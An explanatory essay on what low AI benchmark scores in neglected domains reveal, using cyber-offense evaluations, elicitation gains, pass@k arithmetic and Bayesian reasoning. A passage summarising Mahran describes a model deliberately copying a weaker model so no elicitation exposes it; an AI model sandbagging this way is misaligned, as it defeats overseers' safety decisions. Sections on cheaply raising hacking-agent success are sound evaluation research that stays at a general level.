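# What low AI scores in neglected domains show about lasting inability

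## What a low score measures, and why some domains are neglected

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A fixed set of test tasks is called a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores to sell their models, and both developers and governments use them in safety decisions. If a model fails at the tasks that a harmful act requires, such as breaking into a computer network, they treat the failure as a reason to think the model is safe.

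That reasoning holds only if the failure lasts. Models do much better in some domains than in others, partly because developers work hard on some skills and ignore the rest. An untargeted domain is one in which no developer has deliberately trained or tuned its models to do well. A low score there may reflect a real limit of the technology, or it may be the result of nobody having tried. The term durable incapability covers only real limits, meaning inabilities that would survive a modest targeted effort and the next few model releases.

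### How a model gets its skills

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* classes this as imitation learning, because it pushes the model towards patterns in text that people mostly wrote. At this stage the model gets more practice at whatever people have written about at length, without anyone picking out skills one by one.

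Developers then choose what further training to give the model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples or tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, give the example of a software project with a bug in it. The developer gives the model the project, an instruction to fix the bug and the means to run commands. The model makes many attempts, and a grader, in this case the project's own automatic tests, scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful approaches more likely.

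RL needs some successes to start from, because if every attempt fails, the training program has no basis for rewarding some moves over others. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Ordinary testing is much coarser. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, in which each model usually got ten attempts at a task. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of failing all ten, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. So on any single task, a tester can easily record a zero for a skill that is already strong enough for RL to build on.

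### What the number records

A score measures how a model performs in a particular set-up. The set-up may include a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. Without one, a language model can only write text, not run a program or open a file. The testers also set a budget of attempts, time or tokens, and decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on.

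Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model that Anthropic released in June 2026, got two very different scores on the same test, both correct, depending on the set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a document on the model's tests and risks, includes results on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws in open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of them with one attempt at each, but scored 0 with the company's default safeguards against misuse switched on. Another change to the set-up mattered far less. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, a program that told Sonnet 5 to keep going whenever it stopped early raised its average only from 3.96 to 4.18 out of 16.

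The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect its score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is about 72%. Developers report results for different values of k. According to the list of benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gives CyberGym results as pass@1, while OpenAI gives pass@12 on its capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security exercises that the player solves by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag.

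CTFs are mostly short and self-contained. A cyber range is closer to a real attack because the model must carry out an attack in several steps on a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute put nine flags in one of its ranges and published results for the first three, tested separately. In 2025, models found the easiest of the three increasingly often but seldom found the other two. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Epoch AI, it completed one of the institute's ranges in full in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

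So a score should be reported with its date, because it can quickly become outdated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute found that the horizon for cyber tasks at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a year-old measurement understates the current horizon by a factor of nearly three. Versions of a model that share a name can also score differently. Epoch AI traced part of an argument about Mythos Preview to testers having used two versions of it. An early internal version was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was far ahead.

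Testers know that their scores can be too low. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and it takes time and access that testers often lack. The UK AI Security Institute says it may underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities, because it often cannot fine-tune them, uses less computation than it could and does not always build a special scaffold. A better scaffold alone has raised scores on its cyber tests.

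### Three questions and one number

People use a low score to answer three questions: whether the model can do the task as tested, whether it could do the task with more elicitation, and whether its successors will do it. The test directly measures only the first. A claim of lasting inability is about the other two, for which the score is at best indirect evidence.

Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser and told it to turn one into a working attack. It never succeeded in 250 trials, though in 33 it gained control of a register (a small store inside the processor), which is a partial success. Sonnet 5 could not do the task as tested. Whether somebody could get it to remains unclear, since it had some partial successes and Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity. Concluding from Sonnet 5's zero that language models cannot write Firefox attacks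 would already have been wrong when the score came out, because Mythos 5, a larger model that Anthropic had released earlier the same month, produced a full attack in 221 of 250 trials.

Successors also don't always do better. Sonnet 5 is a better model overall than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, particularly at coding, and it did slightly better on the Firefox test. But it scored 52.7% on CyberGym, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In a domain that nobody is working on, general progress can raise a score, but it can also let the score fall without anyone having a strong reason to fix it.

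### Why effort is uneven

Money is the most obvious reason some domains are neglected. The founder of a company that builds RL tasks told Barber and Denain that AI labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Maths and coding came first, and the growth is now in what the industry calls enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records.

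Developers' announcements fit that account. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it said it had optimised somewhat less for competition problems in maths and computer science and more for real-world tasks that reflect how businesses use its models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes working with experienced professionals to create training data that represents real-world knowledge work.

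*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes the model as the first that OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 77.6% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges, up from 67.4% for the previous model, GPT‑5.2‑Codex. The new training probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work, also rose between the two models, from 64.0% to 77.3%.

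A developer also needs a way to tell success from failure. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to check. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), a model can practise something if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward automatically. Hacking meets these conditions very well, because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Laboratory biology meets them badly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly contrasts cyber skills, which are entirely digital, with biology, where progress generally depends on materials and laboratories. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to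 verify. This doesn't help much in interpreting a low score, because people often disagree about whether a model could do the task.

Some domains are also neglected because they have little data. Code and maths problems are plentiful, but records of how people do rarer jobs are not. Developers can buy or generate some of the missing data. OpenAI uses specialised models to generate examples for domains, languages and tasks where training data is comparatively scarce. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 for a single RL task, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computation to train on each one. Together, these would bring the cost of a thousand tasks to between $2.6 million and $4.4 million, which is a great deal for a university group but very little for a leading developer. Whether a thousand tasks is enough will depend on the domain.

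If developers ignored a domain because no customer would pay for it, the neglect doesn't show how hard the skill would be to train, and one motivated buyer could end it. If they ignored it because nobody can grade the attempts, a newcomer with a modest budget would face the same obstacle. An equally low score is therefore weaker evidence of lasting inability in a domain without customers than in one without a grader.

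### Finding out whether anyone tried

Outsiders have three main sources of evidence on whether a developer trained a model for a particular domain. The best is a plain statement in a system card or an announcement, such as Anthropic's statement that it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Published descriptions of training data are vaguer. The summary that OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act lists broad kinds of source and a few purposes, including reasoning, coding and safety. It does not list cybersecurity as something OpenAI either trained for or left out. If neither source helps, outsiders can guess from the pattern of scores.

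Guesses about what a model was trained on can directly contradict the developer's account. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the model's limited release, reports that Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that it was the first model to get serious RL training on cyberattacks, because its gains were huge in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, and such a spike usually comes from targeted training. Beren admits to having no inside information, and the pattern also fits Anthropic's account, because attacking software draws heavily on the ability to read and write it. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but "security-related" is a vague term, and a large collection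 of debugging tasks could teach much of what an attacker needs without anyone labelling it security.

On either account, the low cyber scores of earlier models were a poor guide to what later models could do. The accounts differ on how much effort the change took. If Beren is right, much smaller models already have the capacity, and anyone with good practice environments could bring it out. That includes the capacity in open-weight models, which anyone can modify and which can't be recalled once published. If the reported account is right, the change took no targeted effort, and a developer could train a model that has the skill without meaning to.

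A developer can also lower a score deliberately. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to selectively reduce its cyber capabilities. Cyber was therefore a targeted domain for that model, and its cyber score doesn't show what the same training would have produced without the effort to reduce it.

The argument over Mythos Preview depends on whether "untargeted" means only that nobody trained the model on the whole task, or also that nobody trained it on the task's parts. A developer may never have trained a model to attack a network but still have spent months training it to read code, run commands and recover from errors, which make up most of an attack. The same is true of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps running there. A low score is less likely to jump when the next general model arrives if nobody has trained models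 on the task's parts either.

A model trained on each part of a task may still fail at the whole task. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions did not name the sequences. They still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example by failing to put the pieces in the right order. But developers can also train models to join steps together. People in the RL industry told Barber and Denain that interest in longer tasks was growing, and one founder expected the future to lie in agents that work through several programs and submit a finished result.

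## How much a low score should change one's mind

A low score is evidence of a lasting inability only if the score would have been less likely had the skill been easy to acquire, meaning that a modest targeted effort or one of the next few models would produce it. In a neglected domain, a model will usually score badly even if the skill is easy to acquire, because nobody has made the effort yet. It will also score badly if the inability is lasting, so the low score should change one's mind very little.

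Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, turns "very little" into a number. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds of durable incapability = prior odds × P(low score | durably incapable) / P(low score | cheaply improvable)

The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(low score | durably incapable) is the probability of a low score if the inability is durable. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

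### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to be durably incapable in a domain or able to improve with little effort. A durably incapable model scores low 95% of the time, and the other 5% covers flukes, such as test answers that leaked into the training text. Because developers haven't targeted the domain, a model that could easily improve also scores low 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a low score raises the probability of durable incapability from 50% to about 53%.

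Now suppose a competent team spends several weeks and a real budget trying to raise the score, and fails. Such a team would fail 95% of the time if the inability is durable, but only 20% of the time if the skill is easy to improve. Applying this likelihood ratio of 4.75 after the earlier one raises the probability of durable inability from 53% to about 84%. Even if the score is unchanged, it is now stronger evidence, because a model with an easily reached skill would probably have improved. For the same reason, a low score in a domain that developers have worked on for years is already considerable evidence of durable inability.

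The 20% is optimistic, though. A skill also counts as cheaply improvable if the next model will have it, even if no effort on today's model would bring it out. Suppose half of all cheaply improvable skills are like that, and that the team fails on those 95% of the time. Its overall chance of failing on a cheaply improvable skill is then 57.5%, and a failure raises the probability only to about 65%. Efforts to improve the current model are therefore much better evidence about that model than about its successors.

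Running the same test more times doesn't help much either. Sonnet 5 failed all 250 attempts at the Firefox attack. If the attempts were independent, its success rate with one scaffold, one set of instructions and no extra training is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Another 250 attempts would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't show how the model would do with a different set-up.

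### Why easy skills go with low scores

The argument depends on the 85% being high. Lack of training is the main reason to think it is, but the way people run and publish tests also raises the figure.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a testing date, so the audit estimated it. Among the 746 that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than about the models tested.

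Small handicaps also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine features of a test set-up that each cut performance by 10%. Together, these would leave 39% of the original performance if they acted independently, although the two researchers note that in practice the features interact. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the reported failures a current model would repeat.

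Other failures have nothing to do with the skill being tested. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an AI agent may stop because it refuses the request, hits a CAPTCHA or runs into an infrastructure fault. A person can fix such problems by hand in a few long trials, but not across hundreds of tasks. A single success is enough to show that the model can do the task at all, though large samples are useful for measuring average performance.

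A model might also fail on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out mathematically what an examiner can learn from behaviour alone. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, and an examiner who can tell them apart will notice this by trying both. But a model that makes finer distinctions than it needs to can ignore them and copy a weaker model exactly, and no amount of elicitation will expose the copy. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates. This matters little in most untargeted domains, where lack of practice explains the low score well enough, but it matters more where a model could have a reason to look weak.

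### Lower bounds and what they leave open

The idea goes back at least to 2020, when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside users. The essayist Gwern (2020) reminded them that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having the model generate text. When GPT-3 failed at something, Gwern nearly always found another prompt or setting that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

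In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) extended this point from knowledge already inside a finished model to anything that could be done to the model afterwards. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. They argue that a successful test shows the model can do at least that much, but a failed test sets no upper bound on its ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best possible performance out of it. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark, and then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers built it a new scaffold.

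This is right about proof, but it doesn't make failed tests worthless. Barnett and Thiergart put it more mildly, saying that a failure to elicit a skill is not, on its own, strong evidence that the skill is missing. In the formula, that is a likelihood ratio a little above 1. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a defender of evaluations also separates the two standards, saying that we can't strictly guarantee a model will never do something, but we can estimate a range for what it could do and act if the top of that range crosses a threshold.

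The quality of such an estimate depends on who did the eliciting and whose abilities they were meant to match. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares the two groups' labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors can plausibly match anything a lone terrorist would get out of a model, so the team's result can reasonably serve as an upper bound for that threat. But a developer probably can't assemble a team that matches the whole machine learning research community, which is the relevant comparison once a model's parameters are public. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems more accurate than treating a low score as either proof or no evidence.

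Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies likelihood ratios to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur argues that the value of a clean result depends on the question, and so rejects the view that clean results are close to worthless. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output. That result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3. If the question is whether the model could produce harmful output under any procedure at all, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however many prompts the testers use.

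Skilled effort can make a failure much stronger evidence. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts would in the rare-harm case. If the campaign would instead succeed 85% of the time against acceptable models, five failures in a row would shift the odds by less than that. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. To estimate the 90%, testers need to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the skill. Kaur finds that developers often have such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate.

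### Could any result count against the argument?

An argument that explains away every low score is suspicious. Its defenders can always say that nobody tried to improve the model in that domain or, if somebody did, that they didn't try hard enough.

The LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies rush to the next model before they have learned what the current one can do, leaving abilities untapped. A commenter asked for a concrete task that current models fail at but could be made to do. The reply was that people will know much more about using models in three years, even if the commenter can't think of an example now. That is probably true of models in general, but no result on a particular task could contradict it.

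The argument can be tested once it includes an amount of effort and an expected gain, for example that three engineers with six weeks and $50,000 would raise a score from 5% to at least 40%. Gains from elicitation can be measured. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers varied only how much reasoning effort Opus used. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 71.1% at the lowest setting to 79.3%, 80.7% and finally 85.6%. With a curve like that, a forecaster can predict roughly how much the next increase in effort should raise the score, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. More effort doesn't always help much. OpenAI gained little when it tried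 to raise the cyber scores of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Commenters under the LessWrong post suggested two further checks. One is to assume, pessimistically, that a model could do as well on messy, hard-to-grade tasks as on the tasks developers trained it on with RL, which gives a rough ceiling for the elicitation gap. The other is to take the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago and see whether maximum elicitation brings them up to today's level. If it doesn't, most of the improvement came from new models rather than from abilities the old ones already had. Another commenter thought METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had gained less by tuning scaffolds than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. If that is typical, a failed scaffolding effort is only weak evidence about the next release, as in the 65% version of the example.

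When an effort to raise a score fails, defenders of the argument can still say that it was the wrong kind of effort, and sometimes they will be right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, rose only weakly when models were given more computation while answering. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but the automated judge may also have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or the scaffold may not have suited the task.

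Somebody who defends the claim this way, expecting most efforts to be of the wrong kind, should put the chance that an effort fails on an easily improved skill at, say, 90% instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio for a failed effort then drops to about 1.06, so the failure barely counts as evidence. But that person has also conceded that an effort would succeed only one time in ten, which makes it hard to keep calling the skill easy to improve.

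### Remembered catch-ups and the prior

Because a low score in an untargeted domain moves the odds so little, the conclusion mostly depends on the prior. People who dismiss low scores tend to base their prior on the many cases they remember of models failing at something and mastering it soon afterwards. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker observes that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives HumanEval, a programming test, as an example of a benchmark on which the top systems quickly reached near-identical scores.

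But these cases are a biased sample. *Open-World Evaluations* points out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for developers to optimise for. A popular benchmark gives them a reason to do so. The record of fast catch-ups therefore comes largely from domains that were easy to train for and that developers started targeting. Domains where nobody can grade the work seldom get a benchmark, and a weakness that stays the same for three years gets little attention.

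People can also remember AI as less capable than it is. Papers that found a failure in an old or cheap model keep circulating after newer models have surpassed it, and readers who see only the abstract may think current models still fail in the same way.

A better prior would come from listing, on a chosen date, every untargeted domain in which models then scored badly, and checking all of them after a fixed period, including those where nothing changed. The check would also record where someone had made a targeted effort. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, keeps its forecasts in roughly this way. It never edits the wording afterwards, and it publishes a verdict with a reason for each. Of 59 forecasts from its 2018 to 2024 editions, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partial hits and 20 as misses, so anyone who remembered only the hits would overestimate its accuracy. The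 forecasts cover AI in general, though, so the hit rate can't serve as the base rate for neglected domains.

The table shows how much the choice of prior matters, using the likelihood ratios from the original example (1.12 for the low score and 4.75 for the failed effort).

| Prior probability of durable incapability | After a low score in an untargeted domain | After a serious effort also fails |
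|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 37% |
| 20% | 22% | 57% |
| 50% | 53% | 84% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |

Someone who starts at 10% because they remember many catch-ups will still think, after a failed effort, that the skill is probably within reach. But if those catch-ups also persuaded them that a serious effort nearly always works on an easily improvable skill, say 95% of the time, then a failure should greatly surprise them. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.05, or 19, and their probability of durable incapability rises from 11% to about 70%. So the people most confident in easy catch-up should change their minds the most after a single well-run attempt fails.

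### When a low score is informative at once

Some low scores are strong evidence of lasting inability even before anyone has tried to improve the model. The clearest case is when a model fails every easy sub-task that the full task requires. General training gives models practice at many component skills, so a model that could easily learn the full task should manage at least some of the simple parts. Suppose a model with a lasting inability fails all of them half the time, while a model that could easily improve does so only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 5, so failing this one quick test raises the probability of lasting inability from 50% to about 83%, nearly as far as the low score and the failed effort to improve the model did together.

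Developers use this reasoning in safety reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a blog post, quotes one developer on a set of capture-the-flag exercises that test basic skill at exploiting software flaws. The developer argues that a model without those skills is unlikely to run an attack on its own or help an expert much, so failing the exercises can rule out these dangers.

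This works only if the sub-task is necessary. Beth Barnes of METR says in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, that it is hard to know exactly which abilities are limiting, and gives this as a reason for testing models on whole tasks. A model may also find a way around a step that a human expert would consider essential. Near misses are weaker evidence of inability than total failure. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that barely fails every component might still reach the required level by learning from the material in front of it during the task.

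Testers also need enough attempts to show that a score of zero means a success rate close to zero. Ten failures in ten attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 26%, and RL can start from a far lower rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 128, roughly the lowest RL can start from, a tester would need about 380 failures in a row. If a model fails that consistently at the easy parts, a developer would have to find easier exercises or supply worked examples before running RL on those parts, so a modest effort is less likely to be enough.

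Finally, a low score is evidence of inability only if the test works. Mythos 5 succeeded at the Firefox attack, so a faulty test is unlikely to explain Sonnet 5's zero. But Sonnet 5 sometimes managed a hard part of the attack, so its zero is weak evidence of a lasting inability.

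## What small efforts have added to cyber scores

Hacking is a good domain for finding out how much a small effort adds to a low score, because it is easy to practise and to grade. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an open-weight model improved on hacking exercises with less than $36 of computing time. (Boyi Wei is not the Wei of the verifier's law.) The model's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its rate on a single attempt, and most of the rise came from letting it try again.

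### Five ways to spend eight hours

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model Alibaba built for programming. They ran it in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges, after removing the tool that let the agent give up. They imagined an attacker with eight hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, who can't consult an expert or a stronger model and learns only from what happens during the attempts and whether the flag was right. They ruled out outside help because it would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself.

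Their main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten that the agent could not have solved, mostly because the servers had gone offline. They split the other 90 by difficulty into 54 development tasks, for improving the agent, and 36 test tasks, for measuring the result.

The attacker can use the computing time in five ways. The simplest is to restart the task after a failure. Another is to let each attempt run longer, by allowing the agent more rounds of issuing a command and reading the result. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its last failed attempt and writes advice on what to stop doing and what to try, which goes into the instructions for the next attempt. Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successes. Wei and colleagues ran the model once over the development tasks and fine-tuned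 it on only the 33 successful runs. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites part of its scaffold while its parameters stay the same, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on the development tasks.

### How pass@k counts retries

To measure the effect of retries, Wei and colleagues ran the agent several times on each task and estimated pass@k with a standard formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(k0 − c, k) / C(k0, k)

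Here k0 is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from those k0 all failed.

Suppose the agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 25%. For pass@5, there are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to pick five runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. An agent that fails three times out of four therefore looks quite reliable if it gets five tries. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

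The pass@k estimate is less trustworthy at the extremes. With no successes in 12 runs, it is zero for every k. With three successes, the estimated pass@10 is 100%, because any ten of the runs must include a success. But if the true success rate is 25%, ten new attempts would all fail about 6% of the time.

### What the $36 bought

The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks with one attempt of 20 rounds at each. A 40% relative gain adds about 23 percentage points, bringing it to 81%. The table shows the average number of the 36 test tasks left unsolved before and after each kind of effort. The starting points differ slightly, apparently because the averages come from different batches of runs.

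| Effort | Unsolved before | Unsolved after | Possible with only one try at the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain attempts instead of one | 15.1 | 7.0 | No |
| Ten rounds of prompt refinement | 16.2 | 6.7 | No |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 | Yes |
| Self-training (five passes over the data) | 16.2 | 16.8 | Yes |
| Workflow refinement (two iterations) | 16.2 | 13.2 | Yes |

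Ten plain attempts already reach 81%, so retries alone account for nearly all of the headline gain. Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the most effective method. It led plain retries at every step from the second attempt on, but always by less than one task. The eight hours also cover fewer rounds of refinement, at most 15 per task compared with up to 33 plain attempts.

This matters because many testers already count retries. OpenAI uses pass@12, and Wei and colleagues mention that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a safety assessment already uses pass@12, spending the $36 would raise its score by much less than 40%. The gain is a fair warning about assessments that report one attempt, or about reading a one-attempt score as a ceiling.

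Retries also have diminishing returns. The agent solved 3.6 more tasks with a second attempt but only 0.3 more with a tenth. Two attempts solved 68% of the tasks. If every task had given the agent the same 58% chance of success, two attempts would have solved 82% and ten would have solved nearly all. The agent evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and retries mainly help with the ones in between.

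The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that after five passes over the 33 successful runs, the model did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But they also count slightly more unsolved tasks per run than before. After ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating the same command twice as often. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, which left enough for only about three attempts per task. The model may have learned something from the 33 examples, but self-training was a worse use of $36 than more attempts.

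Workflow refinement raised the share of test tasks solved on a single attempt the most, from about 55% to 63%. The original agent failed 2.9 tasks per run because the scaffold couldn't read the format of its output, and the refined version failed none for that reason. Fixing this made the agent more useful but didn't add to its knowledge of hacking.

These results all come from easy tasks. Wei and colleagues also tried the original agent on 200 university-level challenges from New York University's competition and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional ones. It solved about 3% of the university tasks and 7% of the professional ones per run. With 30 rounds instead of ten, it solved only 1.7 more of the 200 and 0.5 more of the 40 on average. More attempts also raised these scores, with diminishing returns, but they ran the $36 comparison only on the high-school challenges, so it doesn't show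 that a small budget would turn a 3% score on hard tasks into a high one.

### When an attacker can't try again

Retries help only if the target is the same at each attempt. An attacker with a copy of a program can study it on a private machine indefinitely, and each failure uses only computing time. A live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, block the attacker's address or alert an administrator. Wei and colleagues call such targets stateful, because an attacker's earlier actions affect later attempts. For these targets they set k to 1, which leaves only the three methods in the lower part of the table. An attacker can use those in advance, on a copy or an imitation of the target.

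It isn't always clear in practice whether an attacker can retry. Many organisations run the same software, so an attacker who fails against one can try the next, and having enough similar targets works like a reset. Wei and colleagues therefore count an environment with many duplicates as one that allows retries. So pass@12 may greatly overstate the threat to one well-monitored network but describe a campaign against thousands of ordinary ones fairly well.

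*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that parallel attempts help least on stateful benchmarks. In that paper, "stateful" means only that the model works in a persistent environment, with files and tools, during an attempt. The tester can still reset everything before the next attempt.

### Better scaffolds and longer runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, changing its command-line tool, its instructions and the way it handled long tasks. The success rate on AISI's cyber development set rose by nearly 10 percentage points over AISI's previous best scaffold, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as a non-optimised one to reach a 25% success rate, so the same token budget would allow seven or eight times as many attempts.

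AISI's ten-point gain is much smaller than the 23 points in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but it is probably a better guide to what further work can add after ordinary elicitation, because AISI started from an agent its staff had already tuned. It could still be somewhat too high. Developers use a development set to decide which changes to keep, so part of a gain measured there may not carry over to new tasks.

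AISI also compared plain and elaborate scaffolds on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, over several generations of models. The plain scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and the elaborate one was the best that outside developers had built at the time. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For a long time, a new model in a plain scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less important, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the newest models.

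A small study suggests that specialised scaffolds have lost some of their advantage in security as well. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested several purpose-built agents of increasing complexity on 30 web security challenges, alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code solved 19 and did about as well as the purpose-built agents, and all the agents struggled with the same kinds of challenge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that the gap to human experts increasingly comes from the models' reasoning, and less from the software that manages their context. If so, a weak team with a general coding agent may already have most of what a good scaffold can offer, and a strong team will find it harder to add more.

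Letting a model work for longer, on the other hand, has become more valuable. In 2026 AISI raised the token limit for each of its narrow cyber tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the same frontier models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

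Agents need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports steady gains on two ranges each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau. A zero on a long task with a small budget is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do.

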